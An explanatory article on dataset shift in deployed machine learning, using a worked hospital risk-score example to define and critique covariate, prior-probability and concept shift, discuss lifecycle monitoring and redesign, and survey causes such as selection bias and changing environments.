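# Dataset shift and the return from monitoring to redesign in deployed machine learning

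## What is dataset shift, and where does monitoring fit?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. The model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote, so it works well only while those examples stay typical. An email filter that learned to recognise one year's spam may miss the next year's, even if its code hasn't changed. Monitoring means checking a model after it goes into service, partly to notice such changes. The findings can lead developers to return to work they thought they had finished.

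### A hospital risk score

Many of these models are classifiers, which use a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, often by estimating a probability. Suppose a hospital wants early warning of patients who are about to get worse. Its developers collect past patients' records, each containing features, written x (age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results), and a label, written y, which is 1 if the patient needed intensive care within 48 hours and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit the past labels. The trained model then uses a new patient's features to compute a risk score.

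To keep the arithmetic small, imagine a single feature, a fast or a normal heart rate, and 1,000 invented patients.

| | Needed intensive care | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Normal heart rate | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the share of patients in each of the four inner cells; 6% had a fast heart rate and also needed intensive care. A marginal distribution uses the totals for one variable and ignores the other. Under P(x), 20% of patients had a fast heart rate, and under P(y), 10% needed intensive care. A conditional distribution fixes one variable and describes the other. Of the 200 patients with a fast heart rate, 60 needed intensive care, so P(y = 1 | fast) is 30%, against 5% for everyone else. Of the 100 intensive care patients, 60 had a fast heart rate, so P(fast | y = 1) is 60%. Multiplying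 either conditional probability by the marginal probability of the fixed value gives the joint probability of 0.06, as 0.30 × 0.20 or 0.60 × 0.10.

A sensible model would learn from this table to output 30% for one group and 5% for the other. Those numbers are useful for next month's patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the table. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 book that gave the problem its name, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observe that textbook techniques assume the data have the same distribution in training and in use.

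The assumption enters through the quantity that training tries to make small. For a classifier f with parameters ω, the probability of a wrong answer is

R(ω) = ∫ L(y, f(x, ω)) p(x, y) dx dy,

where L is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. The integral averages the errors over the joint distribution p(x, y), so common kinds of case count heavily and rare ones hardly at all. Developers want this average for the patients the model will meet, but they can estimate it only from the patients they already have. If the two joint distributions differ, a low error rate on the old patients no longer guarantees a low one on the new.

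### The definition and its rivals

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, turned that mismatch into a formal definition, the first in their paper. Dataset shift appears when

P_tr(y, x) ≠ P_tst(y, x),

that is, when the joint distributions in training and in test differ. The word "test" can mislead here. In everyday machine learning a test set is a portion of the collected data that developers hold back from training. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mean the data in the environment where the classifier will be deployed. If the hospital splits five years of records at random and trains on one half, the other half comes from the same distribution by construction. A good result on it is no evidence about patients who arrive two years later.

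The definition is also wide. It requires a difference between the distributions and leaves open whether anyone is worse off. Suppose the hospital opens a cardiac unit, and 400 of every 1,000 patients now have a fast heart rate, while the risk within each group stays at 30% and 5%. The share of patients who have a fast heart rate and need intensive care doubles from 6% to 12%, so this is dataset shift. Yet the model's two outputs are still right. A harmful shift is one that makes the predictions worse by some stated measure, and much of the difficulty of monitoring lies in telling harmful shifts from the rest. (The paper goes on to divide dataset shift into covariate, prior probability and concept shift, according to which part of the joint distribution moves.)

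Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers had no agreed name for the subject and sometimes defined the same term differently. Some wrote about "concept drift", emphasizing changes in what the classes mean, while others wrote about "changing environments". "Changes of classification" described an old classifier applied to a new dataset whose classes had a different distribution. "Fractures between data" came from work in which a classifier built on one laboratory's data failed on another's. Moreno-Torres and colleagues said this inconsistency made literature searches difficult and discussion confusing. They recommended using "dataset shift", the 2009 book's term, for every case in which the training and test distributions differ.

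The paper's concluding list reserves "dataset shift" for whatever falls outside the three named kinds, which contradicts its earlier definition. The earlier definition is the better guide because it is the formal one and agrees with the 2009 book.

The paper also briefly surveys remedies. One family of methods reweights the training cases by P_tst(x)/P_tr(x) so that the old data match the new mix of patients. After the cardiac unit opens, each old record with a fast heart rate would get a weight of 2 (0.40/0.20), and every other record would get a weight of 0.75 (0.60/0.80). Other methods adjust some of a trained classifier's parameters to fit the new data, detect and describe the difference between two datasets, or transform one dataset until it matches another. All of these techniques are for someone who already has a classifier and two datasets. The paper doesn't describe a development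 process or a way to return from monitoring to an earlier decision. The idea of returning to earlier decisions comes from later writing on the machine learning lifecycle.

### From problem definition to monitoring

The lifecycle is the sequence of work that takes a model from a first idea into service and keeps it there. Authors divide it differently. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) uses seven phases: problem understanding and requirements, data collection, data pre-processing, model creation and training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring. Combining the two data phases gives six.

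During problem definition, a team decides what the score is for and what it should predict. Whether a patient receives "intensive care within 48 hours" depends on how many beds the hospital has and whom its doctors choose to admit, as well as on the patient's condition. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) advise teams to write down measurable success criteria at this stage. In their example, a factory's manual quality check fails 3% of the time, and the factory wants a lower failure rate, so the model must be more than 97% accurate. They also combine this step with a first look at the data, because in their experience teams often change their objectives once they see what data they have.

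Next the developers gather and clean the records, attach labels and choose features. They train the model, then evaluate it on cases it has not seen. If the model misses its criteria, the team goes back to modelling or data preparation, or ends the project, before any patient is involved. In deployment, they connect the model to the hospital's systems. Studer and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation at this stage under steadily more realistic conditions, since the live data may not resemble the training data.

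Monitoring is the newest of the six steps. CRISP-DM, the data mining standard on which Studer and colleagues built, has no such phase. It grew out of projects in which analysts extracted knowledge from a body of data. Studer and colleagues added a monitoring and maintenance phase because a risk score, by contrast, keeps producing predictions for years. The main cause of decay they name is a violation of the assumption that the training data and the live inputs come from the same distribution. This is the condition that the 2012 definition expresses in symbols.

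### Why the arrows point backwards

Monitoring comes at the end of the sequence, but the decision that needs correcting was usually made earlier. If the hospital starts to admit patients from a new district, the problem is the sample the developers collected. If it changes its rules for admission to intensive care, the label changes meaning, and the team must return to problem definition. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a change of units from kilograms to grams. This is a fault in the data supply, and the model may need no change once someone repairs the fault.

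Diagrams of the lifecycle therefore include arrows back to earlier stages. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) describe a nine-stage workflow at Microsoft in which evaluation and monitoring can each lead back to any previous stage. They link one of these returns directly to dataset shift, saying that engineers who notice a large gap between the training data and the real world may collect more representative data and run the workflow again. If the problem itself changes, the engineers may revisit choices from the first stage. The study drew on 14 interviews and 551 survey responses, but the workflow was already in common use at the company and had precedents in data mining. The arrows show which returns are possible, not how often teams make them.

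*Management of Machine Learning Lifecycle Artifacts* (2022), a survey, also describes loops from operation to any earlier step, triggered by insufficient accuracy or new data. In other accounts, the work doesn't go back as far. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), writing about safety-critical systems in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe data gathered in operation flowing back into data management, which may lead to new models. Nigenda and colleagues, describing Amazon's own monitoring product, write that the cycle restarts when someone fixes the source of the problem or when the team prepares new data and retrains.

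Two accounts describe a return to the start of a project. Molino and Ré (2021) write in *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* that what a team learns from monitoring helps it identify the business need for the next cycle. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) use a twelve-stage lifecycle to examine a clinical system that predicts which patients with Type 2 diabetes are at risk of high blood pressure. They argue that a significant update to such a system may prompt the people it affects to revisit the planning and problem formulation, and to ask whether the system is an appropriate intervention at all.

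Monitoring products and fairness reviews probably differ in reach partly because they have different purposes. A monitoring product is meant to keep a given model running, while a fairness review has reason to question whether the model should exist. The difference matters in practice because retraining on last month's records and redefining what the score predicts are very different amounts of work, and a drop in performance alone does not show which one the hospital needs.

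### Two ways to measure a risk score

A risk score's performance has at least two aspects. One is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the hospital's model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 30% risk will go on to need intensive care. Doctors depend on calibration when they use the number itself, for instance to decide whether a patient's risk justifies a treatment with side effects.

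The other side, ranking, is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who needed intensive care than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The two-output model from the table scores 0.72, which is modest, as expected from a single feature.

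A change can damage a model's calibration and leave its discrimination almost intact. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk in both groups, to 15% and 2.5%, while the mix of heart rates stays the same. The model still outputs 30% and 5%, twice the true risk for every patient. Its AUROC only falls from 0.72 to 0.71, because patients with a fast heart rate are still more likely to need intensive care. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list ROC analysis among the robust ways to choose a classifier, since ideally it is unaffected by changes in class proportions, though they note that this claim is controversial. That insensitivity can help when choosing between models, but it is a risk in monitoring, because a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would see almost nothing wrong while its doctors acted on risks twice as high as the real ones.

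## What are covariate, prior and concept shift?

A joint distribution can change in several ways, and a risk score stays more accurate under some changes than others. The hospital's score remained accurate for each patient after the cardiac unit opened, but after the new treatment was introduced, every score was double the patient's actual risk. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes and which stays fixed.

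They start from the two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

As arithmetic, neither version is better. The paper chooses between them according to what causes what.

### Causes and effects

In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) divided classification problems by the direction of causation. In an X→Y problem, the features cause the label. Their example is a golfer who plays only if the weather is pleasant and the day is free. In a Y→X problem, the label causes the features, as an infection causes fever, coughing and weakness. If the infection spreads, a clinic will see more patients with those symptoms, but the infection will cause the same symptoms as before unless the organism mutates.

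The causal direction suggests which conditional distribution will stay stable. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the mechanism linking a cause to its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In an X→Y problem the mechanism is P(y|x), so the golfer's rule still holds in a rainy month. In a Y→X problem the mechanism is P(x|y), and P(y|x) is much less stable because it depends on how common each class is. For example, the same fever is stronger evidence of flu in January than in July.

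Schölkopf and colleagues find this assumption plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it". It is less plausible for a hospital, where doctors may admit only the sickest patients to intensive care when beds run short. A surge of ill people can therefore change the admission rule as well.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their example of a Y→X problem and credit card fraud as their example of an X→Y problem, on the ground that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The fraud example isn't convincing, because a thief's possession of the card causes the odd purchases, not the reverse. Fawcett and Flach, who supplied the distinction, put mobile phone fraud among the Y→X problems. They describe fraudsters and legitimate customers as two populations whose behaviour mixes in the account records. *Dataset Shift in Classification*,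 Moreno-Torres's doctoral thesis (2013), repeats the credit card example, so the choice was probably deliberate.

The claim that the features cause the label is defensible in one case, when the bank's label records a verdict that an analyst reached by looking at the transactions. But the label then means "judged to be fraud", so a change in the analysts' habits would change it even if thieves behaved as before.

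The hospital's label is ambiguous in the same way. If a doctor orders a transfer because of a patient's heart rate, heart rate is a cause of the label. But an infection that speeds up the heart and makes the transfer necessary is a common cause of both, a possibility that Schölkopf and colleagues rule out by assumption. The two-way split also leaves out cases where some features are causes of the label and others are effects. In a hospital, age might be a cause and blood pressure an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) combines both kinds of feature in one model.

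Nobody knows how often classifiers predict a cause from its effects rather than an effect from its causes. Fawcett and Flach thought it impossible to say which should be more common. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), predicting a cause from its effects seemed more common. If so, developers should be cautious about assuming that P(y|x) will stay the same.

### The definitions

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature. Definition 2 in the paper says that covariate shift appears only in X→Y problems, and is the case where

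P_tr(y|x) = P_tst(y|x) and P_tr(x) ≠ P_tst(x).

The cardiac unit meets both conditions. Earlier writers had used the term so loosely that a definition was useful. Nitesh Chawla, one of the 2012 authors, had co-written a paper in their survey that described covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the opposite of Definition 2.

Definition 3 is the mirror image. Prior probability shift appears only in Y→X problems, and is the case where

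P_tr(x|y) = P_tst(x|y) and P_tr(y) ≠ P_tst(y).

The "prior" is the probability of a class before anyone looks at the features. Suppose an epidemic doubles the share of patients who need intensive care, from 10% to 20%, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 now need intensive care, and 120 of those have a fast heart rate, as do about 124 of the other 800. The risk for a patient with a fast heart rate is now 120 out of 244, or 49%, but the model still gives 30%. For a patient with a normal heart rate, the risk is 11%, but the model gives 5%.

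Concept shift, in Definition 4, is a change in the relation between features and label. Its form depends on the direction of cause:

- in X→Y problems, P_tr(y|x) ≠ P_tst(y|x) and P_tr(x) = P_tst(x);
- in Y→X problems, P_tr(x|y) ≠ P_tst(x|y) and P_tr(y) = P_tst(y).

The treatment that halved the risk fits the X→Y form, if heart rate counts as a cause. A mutation that gave an infection new symptoms without making it more common would fit the Y→X form. The paper shows how bad this can get with an example that has a single feature, whose values cluster around −2 and +2. At first, nearly every case above zero belongs to class 1. After the shift, class 1 occupies only a narrow band around zero, where there are hardly any cases. Because the new rule treats positive and negative values alike, a classifier that still splits at zero is wrong exactly half the time. The feature's distribution does not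 change, so no check of the inputs could reveal the problem.

In the remaining case, both parts of the factorisation change: P(y|x) and P(x) in X→Y problems, or P(x|y) and P(y) in Y→X problems. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include these shifts for completeness, but say they are rarer than the others and so hard that they currently consider them "impossible to solve".

In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) found no reason to believe that shifts in both P(x) and P(y|x) are rare. A thermometer that starts to read half a degree too high can cause one, because moving every case the same distance in the same direction is enough to change both distributions. Souza and colleagues add that in a continuous stream of data the change may come in small steps, which an algorithm can follow. Whether such a shift is impossible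 to correct also depends on what the developers have. They can fit a new model if they have enough new labelled cases, whatever changed, but they have no basis for a correction if they have no new labels and make no assumption about what stayed the same.

The word "only" in Definitions 2 and 3 is also too strong. Suppose a clinic that diagnoses flu starts admitting only patients with a fever. Flu causes fever, so this is a Y→X problem. Because the clinic selects patients on a feature it records, the probability of flu given the recorded features stays the same, and only the mix of patients changes. The equations of covariate shift hold even though the causal condition fails. Causal direction is a reason to expect one kind of shift over another, but it doesn't rule the other out.

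### A prior shift that leaves the error rate alone

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use an example of prior shift with one feature and two classes to show that shift can matter. Within each class, the feature follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance 0.5, centred on +1.5 for class 1 and −1.5 for class 0. The classes are equally common in training, but class 1 makes up 80% of cases in use.

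For two Gaussians with the same variance, the logarithm of the odds is a straight line in x. Its slope is the distance between the centres divided by the variance, here 3/0.5 = 6:

log [P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x)] = 6x + log [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

The best boundary is where the odds are even, which makes the left side zero. When the classes are equally common, the last term is also zero and the boundary is at x = 0. With an 80:20 split, the last term is log 4, about 1.39, so the boundary moves to −1.39/6, or about −0.23, and a wider range of x is assigned to the more common class.

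| Errors per 10,000 cases after the shift | Old boundary (0) | New boundary (−0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 taken for class 0 | 136 | 57 |
| Class 0 taken for class 1 | 34 | 73 |
| Total | 170 | 130 |

The old boundary has an error rate of 1.7% both before and after the shift. It lies midway between the two centres and misclassifies 1.7% of each class, so the total is the same for any mixture of the classes. After the shift, moving the boundary would lower the rate to 1.3%, but a team that tracked the error rate would see no change and would have no sign that a better rule was available. The paper claims only that performance will be "suboptimal", which is right, although it introduces the example as showing a negative effect on performance.

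Other measures would change even though the error rate does not. At x = 0 the model gives class 1 a probability of 50%, but the true figure is now 80%, so the model is badly calibrated near the boundary. The share of cases it assigns to class 1 also rises, from 50% to 79%. The error rate stays constant because the example is symmetric, and with an off-centre boundary it would rise or fall.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) found a similar insensitivity. Changing the class proportions in the training data reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, whereas adding noise to the inputs reduced it by about 2 points at a moderate level and led to severe failures at a higher one. The paper's conclusion that prior shift is benign and covariate shift catastrophic is too sweeping. Accuracy is the measure least likely to reflect a change in class proportions when the classes are well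 separated. Noise also blurs the relation between an input and its label, so it generally changes P(y|x), which Definition 2 requires to stay fixed.

### A covariate shift that isn't one

The paper's companion example, in Figure 4, has a more serious fault. The training data are the same two Gaussians, at −1.5 and +1.5, which the paper describes as the distributions of the two classes. In use, the Gaussian at +1.5 moves to +0.5. The paper states that P(y|x) remains unchanged, but its figure shows the best boundary moving.

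If every error counts the same, the best decision at a given x is whichever class is more probable there. That depends only on P(y|x), not on how many cases have that value of x, so the best decision boundary can't move while P(y|x) stays fixed.

The boundary in the figure moves because class 1 has moved. With class 1 centred on +0.5 and the classes still equally common, the log odds become 4x + 2, and the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5. At x = 0, the probability of class 1 rises from 50% to 88%, so P(y|x) has changed. P(x|y) has also changed but P(y) has not, so this is concept shift under the Y→X half of Definition 4. In an X→Y problem, it would be one of the remaining cases described as "impossible".

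Suppose instead that P(y|x) stays fixed and only the mix of x values moves. The distribution of features is then exactly the same as when the class moves, so a team with no new labels could not tell which had happened, even though the results are very different. If the class moved, the old boundary errs on 12.8% of cases and a new one would err on 7.9%. If only the mix of x values moved, the old boundary errs on about 5.7% and is still the best possible.

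The paper's simpler illustration of covariate shift, given with Definition 2, is sound. It fixes P(y|x) with an explicit formula that crosses 50% at zero, and moves the two clusters of cases inward from ±2 to ±1. The paper says this example does not show why shift matters. However, although the best boundary stays at zero, its error rate rises from about 0.5% to about 6%, because many more cases now fall where the outcome is uncertain. A model that had the exact probabilities would show the same rise. An alarm on the error rate would therefore go off even though retraining would not help, which is the reverse of the prior-shift example.

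### When covariate shift does harm

A model that had learned P(y|x) correctly everywhere would stay correct under any covariate shift, even if its cases became harder. Real models fall short, usually because they can't represent the true relation or had too few cases in some region to learn it.

Suppose the risk of needing intensive care at a hospital is 4% at age 40, 5% at 50, 6% at 60 and 20% at 80. Developers who fit a straight line to patients aged 40 to 60 will get an excellent fit, but the line will give 8% at 80. If the hospital starts to receive 80-year-olds from a nursing home, the model will underestimate their risk by more than half, even though the risk at each age has not changed. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters, here the line's slope and intercept, can match the true risk at every age.

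A more flexible model could follow the relationship in elderly patients, but only with enough of them to learn from. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that an unchanged P(y|x) does not by itself justify keeping the old prediction rule. Learning from limited data may favour simple functions that fit well where the training cases were dense and poorly where the new ones fall. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) likewise notes that a model that was sound when built can perform worse because the applicants have moved into a region with little training data.

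The distinction affects whether reweighting the old cases to match the new mix helps. It helps the straight line, because the weights make the line fit better at the ages that are common in the new mix. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews earlier work suggesting that, for models with a fixed set of parameters, weighting is necessary when the model is misspecified and unnecessary when the model can represent the true relationship.

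*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger version. Maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, uses only the old data. For a large set of problems in which the model is well specified, it still achieves the best error rate that any method could. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, its excess loss on the new cases shrinks in proportion to

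Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training cases. The matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information the old and new kinds of case carry about each parameter, and Tr adds up the diagonal of their combination. If predictions for the new patients depend on a parameter about which the old patients revealed little, this number is large and the developers need many more cases. So the theorem doesn't make thin data harmless. It says that reweighting is no cure for them.

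Weighting can make a model worse. In one simulation in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the training values centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new values centred on 1.8 or 2.0. Only about 2% of the training cases lay above 2.0, so a few of them received very large weights and the fitted model depended heavily on which ones happened to be in the sample. Fully weighted regression did poorly under the stronger shift, even though the model was misspecified, which is when weighting should help. Unweighted regression stayed competitive when the data were few and noisy. Averaging models with different degrees of weighting generally did well.

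### The slip in the conclusion

The paper's concluding list defines prior probability shift again, as the case where P(y) changes and P(y|x) stays the same, whereas in Definition 3 it is P(x|y) that stays the same. This seemingly small slip reverses the practical advice.

P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the cases that arrive. If P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only because P(x) has changed, which is covariate shift. This happened in the cardiac unit, where the share of patients who needed intensive care rose from 10% to 15% only because more of them had fast heart rates. The model's outputs of 30% and 5% were still correct. In the epidemic, which is prior shift by Definition 3, the correct probabilities were 49% and 11%. A team that used the conclusion's definition of prior shift would expect the old probabilities to remain correct, but they need to be adjusted for the new class proportions.

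The epidemic does not count as prior shift under the concluding list. P(y|x) has changed, which rules out both covariate shift and the restated prior shift. It can't be concept shift either, because P(x) has changed and P(x|y) has not. The list therefore groups it with the remaining shifts, although it is one of the easier ones to handle. The 2013 thesis uses P(x|y), as Definition 3 does, and this is the correct version.

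González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, show how easily this confusion arises. They describe a system that learned to read the digits 0 to 9 and then meets only 0 and 1. At first they say that P(y|x) is unchanged, because a 1 still looks the same. A page later they correct this in general terms, explaining that a change in class proportions does alter P(y|x). For example, a smudged stroke may be a 1 or a 7 among ten digits, but it is almost certainly a 1 where only 0 and 1 occur.

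The two versions of the definition agree only if the classes never overlap. When each value of x can belong to only one class, P(y|x) is 0 or 1 whatever the class proportions, so a change in those proportions is both prior shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues remove this ambiguity by calling a shift covariate only if P(x|y) changes.

### Later taxonomies

González and colleagues work on quantification, the task of estimating what share of a group belongs to each class. For example, an epidemiologist may want to know how many people have an infection without needing to know which ones. Because their goal is to estimate class proportions, they describe what happens to all four distributions under each kind of shift.

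| Kind of shift | P(x) | P(y) | P(x given y) | P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Global pure covariate | changes | same | changes | same |
| Global mixed covariate | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Local covariate | changes | changes | changes | same, except in extreme cases |
| Concept | same | changes | changes | changes |

The most useful addition is local covariate shift, which comes from subgroups within a class. Marine biologists often combine many species of plankton into a few broad classes. If one species blooms, the class becomes more common and its typical appearance changes. Fawcett and Flach had already noticed the same difficulty in phone fraud, where legitimate customers include both businesses and teenagers. In the hospital, a flu epidemic might add patients who all need intensive care for the same reason,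 and they may have faster heart rates than other intensive-care patients. Such an epidemic would break Definition 3's assumption that each class keeps its appearance as it grows.

The paper then tests six quantification methods on Amazon reviews. When the share of positive reviews changed by 50 percentage points, counting the reviews that a classifier labelled positive gave an estimate of the new share that was off by about 17 points. A method that repeatedly re-estimates the class proportions was off by 2 or 3. But methods that worked well under prior shift didn't necessarily work well under other kinds of shift, and none worked well under all of them. This is good evidence that the distinction between kinds of shift matters in practice, although the experiments used artificial shifts.

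Their example of a damaged sensor is doubtful as a case of global pure covariate shift, in which P(y|x) stays the same. If a thermometer starts to read a degree too high, a reading of 38 °C comes from a patient whose temperature is 37 °C, so the risk associated with that reading falls. Souza and colleagues use this kind of displacement to illustrate a change in P(y|x).

The table also shows that the 2012 definitions overlap. Under global pure covariate shift, P(x|y) changes and P(y) does not. This is concept shift under Definition 4 if the problem is Y→X, but the same figures are covariate shift if it is X→Y. The name depends on a causal judgement about which reasonable people can disagree, as the fraud example shows.

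The term "concept drift" is even looser. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed replacing it with "concept shift", but the older term survived, especially among researchers who study data streams. Webb, Lee and colleagues define a concept as the entire joint distribution P(X, Y), so any change in that distribution is drift. Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021), in *SHIFT15M*, a dataset of fashion images, say that concept drift occurs when either P(y|x) or P(x|y) changes. This definition covers nearly all prior shift and most covariate shift. In the cardiac unit, the share of intensive care patients with a fast heart rate rises from 60% to 80%. This is a change in P(x|y), so their definition would count it as concept drift even though every risk score is still right. *Shift Happens* (2021) is stricter and treats concept shift as a special case of the shifts in which both conditional distributions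 change.

The stream researchers add time to Moreno-Torres's 2012 definitions, which compare two snapshots. Souza and colleagues distinguish an abrupt change from an incremental one, which passes through intermediate states, and from a gradual one, in which old and new cases alternate until the new ones take over. They also allow for old patterns that return. These differences can affect whether anyone notices a shift. For example, two classes may move through the feature space until they have exchanged places, leaving P(x) the same in the first and last snapshots. Someone who compared only those two snapshots would need labels to find the change, but someone who followed the steps in between might not.

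The type of shift can also depend on which features the developers recorded. Suppose that half of the patients with fast heart rates are over 70 and have a 40% risk, and that the younger half have a 20% risk. The average risk is 30%, as before. If older patients come to make up 80% of the group, the average rises to 36%. For a model that includes age, this is covariate shift, because the risk at each combination of age and heart rate is unchanged, but for a model that uses heart rate alone, P(y|x) has changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that, in general, covariate shift may no longer be covariate shift once a feature is removed, while prior shift remains prior shift. An apparent change in the relation between features and label may therefore mean that a feature is missing.

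Without new labels, the choice of category is partly a guess, and it can change the estimates a great deal. Suppose the hospital learns only that the share of patients with fast heart rates has risen from 20% to 30%. Under covariate shift, the risks of 30% for these patients and 5% for the others still apply, so 12.5% of all patients will need intensive care. Under prior shift, the rise comes from a larger share of seriously ill patients, which must be 32.5% to explain it. That is 200 more intensive care patients in every 1,000. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that the two assumptions tend to give markedly different estimates and that nobody can know in advance which one holds. It recommends the prior-shift model where the class causes the features. To apply that advice, the hospital must decide whether a fast heart rate is a symptom of the coming crisis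 or one of the doctors' reasons for the transfer.

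## Why do data change after a model is deployed?

When new labels are missing, the cause of a shift is often the best clue to its type. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the types of shift from two causes, sample selection bias and non-stationary environments. Sample selection bias may lead to covariate shift, for instance, but it isn't the same thing. Later work has given more attention to a third cause, which is that people act on a model's predictions and so change the outcomes it was meant to predict.

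### Biased samples

Sample selection bias is a flaw in data collection or labelling that gives some cases a better chance than others of entering the training set. Social scientists, for example, find students at their own university easier to survey than prisoners. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the flaw with a selection variable s, which is 1 if a case enters the training set and 0 if it doesn't. The training data then follow

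P_tr(x, y) = P(s=1|x, y) P(x, y) / P(s=1).

(Their Definition 5 omits the denominator, whose only role is to make the probabilities add up to 1.) Definitions 6 to 9 distinguish four cases by what the chance of selection depends on.

| Case | Chance of selection | Shift it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | same for every case | none |
| Missing at random (MAR) | depends only on x | covariate |
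| Missing at random-class (MARC) | depends only on y | prior probability |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | may depend on both | any of the three kinds, or several |

Suppose the hospital loses half its records of patients with a normal heart rate, which is a MAR loss. The risks in the remaining records are still 30% and 5%, and only the mix of patients has changed. If it instead loses half its records of patients who did not need intensive care, the loss is MARC, and the risks in the remaining records rise to 46% and 10%. A model trained on them will overestimate every patient's risk.

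Credit scoring is a standard example. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it approves the loan, so rejected applicants never get a label, a problem the industry calls reject inference. The bank does keep everyone's application form. If its past decisions used only what was on the forms, the data are MAR, and the bank can estimate each applicant's chance of approval and give more weight to approved applicants of a kind it usually rejected. But if loan officers also relied on accurate impressions from interviews, the approved applicants were more likely to repay than rejected ones with identical forms. The data are then MNAR, and a model trained on them will overestimate how likely the rejected applicants were to repay.

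A strict cut-off is worse because if the bank rejects everyone below a certain income, P(s=1|x) is zero for those applicants and there are no cases to weight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this censorship and suggest treating it as MNAR. The best-known MNAR method, Heckman's, fits a model of selection and uses it to correct a model of the outcome. It assumes normally distributed errors and often needs a variable that predicts selection but is not in the outcome model. The bank can get the missing repayment records only by approving some applicants it would normally reject.

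Selection can also depend on something not among the features. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) simulates a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a scan. The scan's values rise with both the volume and the dose of contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see. If researchers discard poor images, selection depends on x, which causes covariate shift. If patients who had a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, P(y|x) changes, even though the dose has no effect on the tumour. The dose then accounts for more of the high values in the selected data, so the model learns to associate those values with tumours smaller than it should.

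Selection bias can't explain every shift, because it can remove cases from the target population but can't add new ones. If a hospital closes its maternity ward, no selection from its present patients could produce its old maternity records. Strictly speaking, selection bias also isn't a change after deployment, since the sample was unrepresentative from the start and monitoring only reveals this. Testing the model on a second dataset might not have revealed it earlier, because, as Dockès and colleagues point out, independent studies can share the same bias, for instance if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit.

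### Time, place and adversaries

In a non-stationary environment, the population itself differs between training and use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention a classifier of remote sensing images that is applied in a new season or to a different terrain, and a direct mail campaign whose likely customers vary from city to city. Such differences can produce any of the three kinds of shift.

A model can perform much worse when it is used in a new place. In their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients.

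Unlike other causes of shift, adversaries respond to the classifier. Once a spam filter learns that a phrase marks spam, spammers have a reason to drop it, and doing so changes P(x|y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, so a correction designed for one kind may not last.

People who aren't criminals may also adapt to a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, describes a hypothetical patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra care after leaving hospital and exaggerates symptoms to qualify. Exaggerated symptoms are weaker evidence of illness than real ones, so P(y|x) changes as well as P(x).

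### New treatments, tests and codes

Sometimes the patients stay the same but their care or their records change. Finlayson and colleagues collected many medical examples. Predictions of cardiovascular disease became miscalibrated over time, a trend best explained by the spread of statins. Older tests for troponin, a protein in the blood, were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in several other conditions, so a positive result is now weaker evidence of a heart attack.

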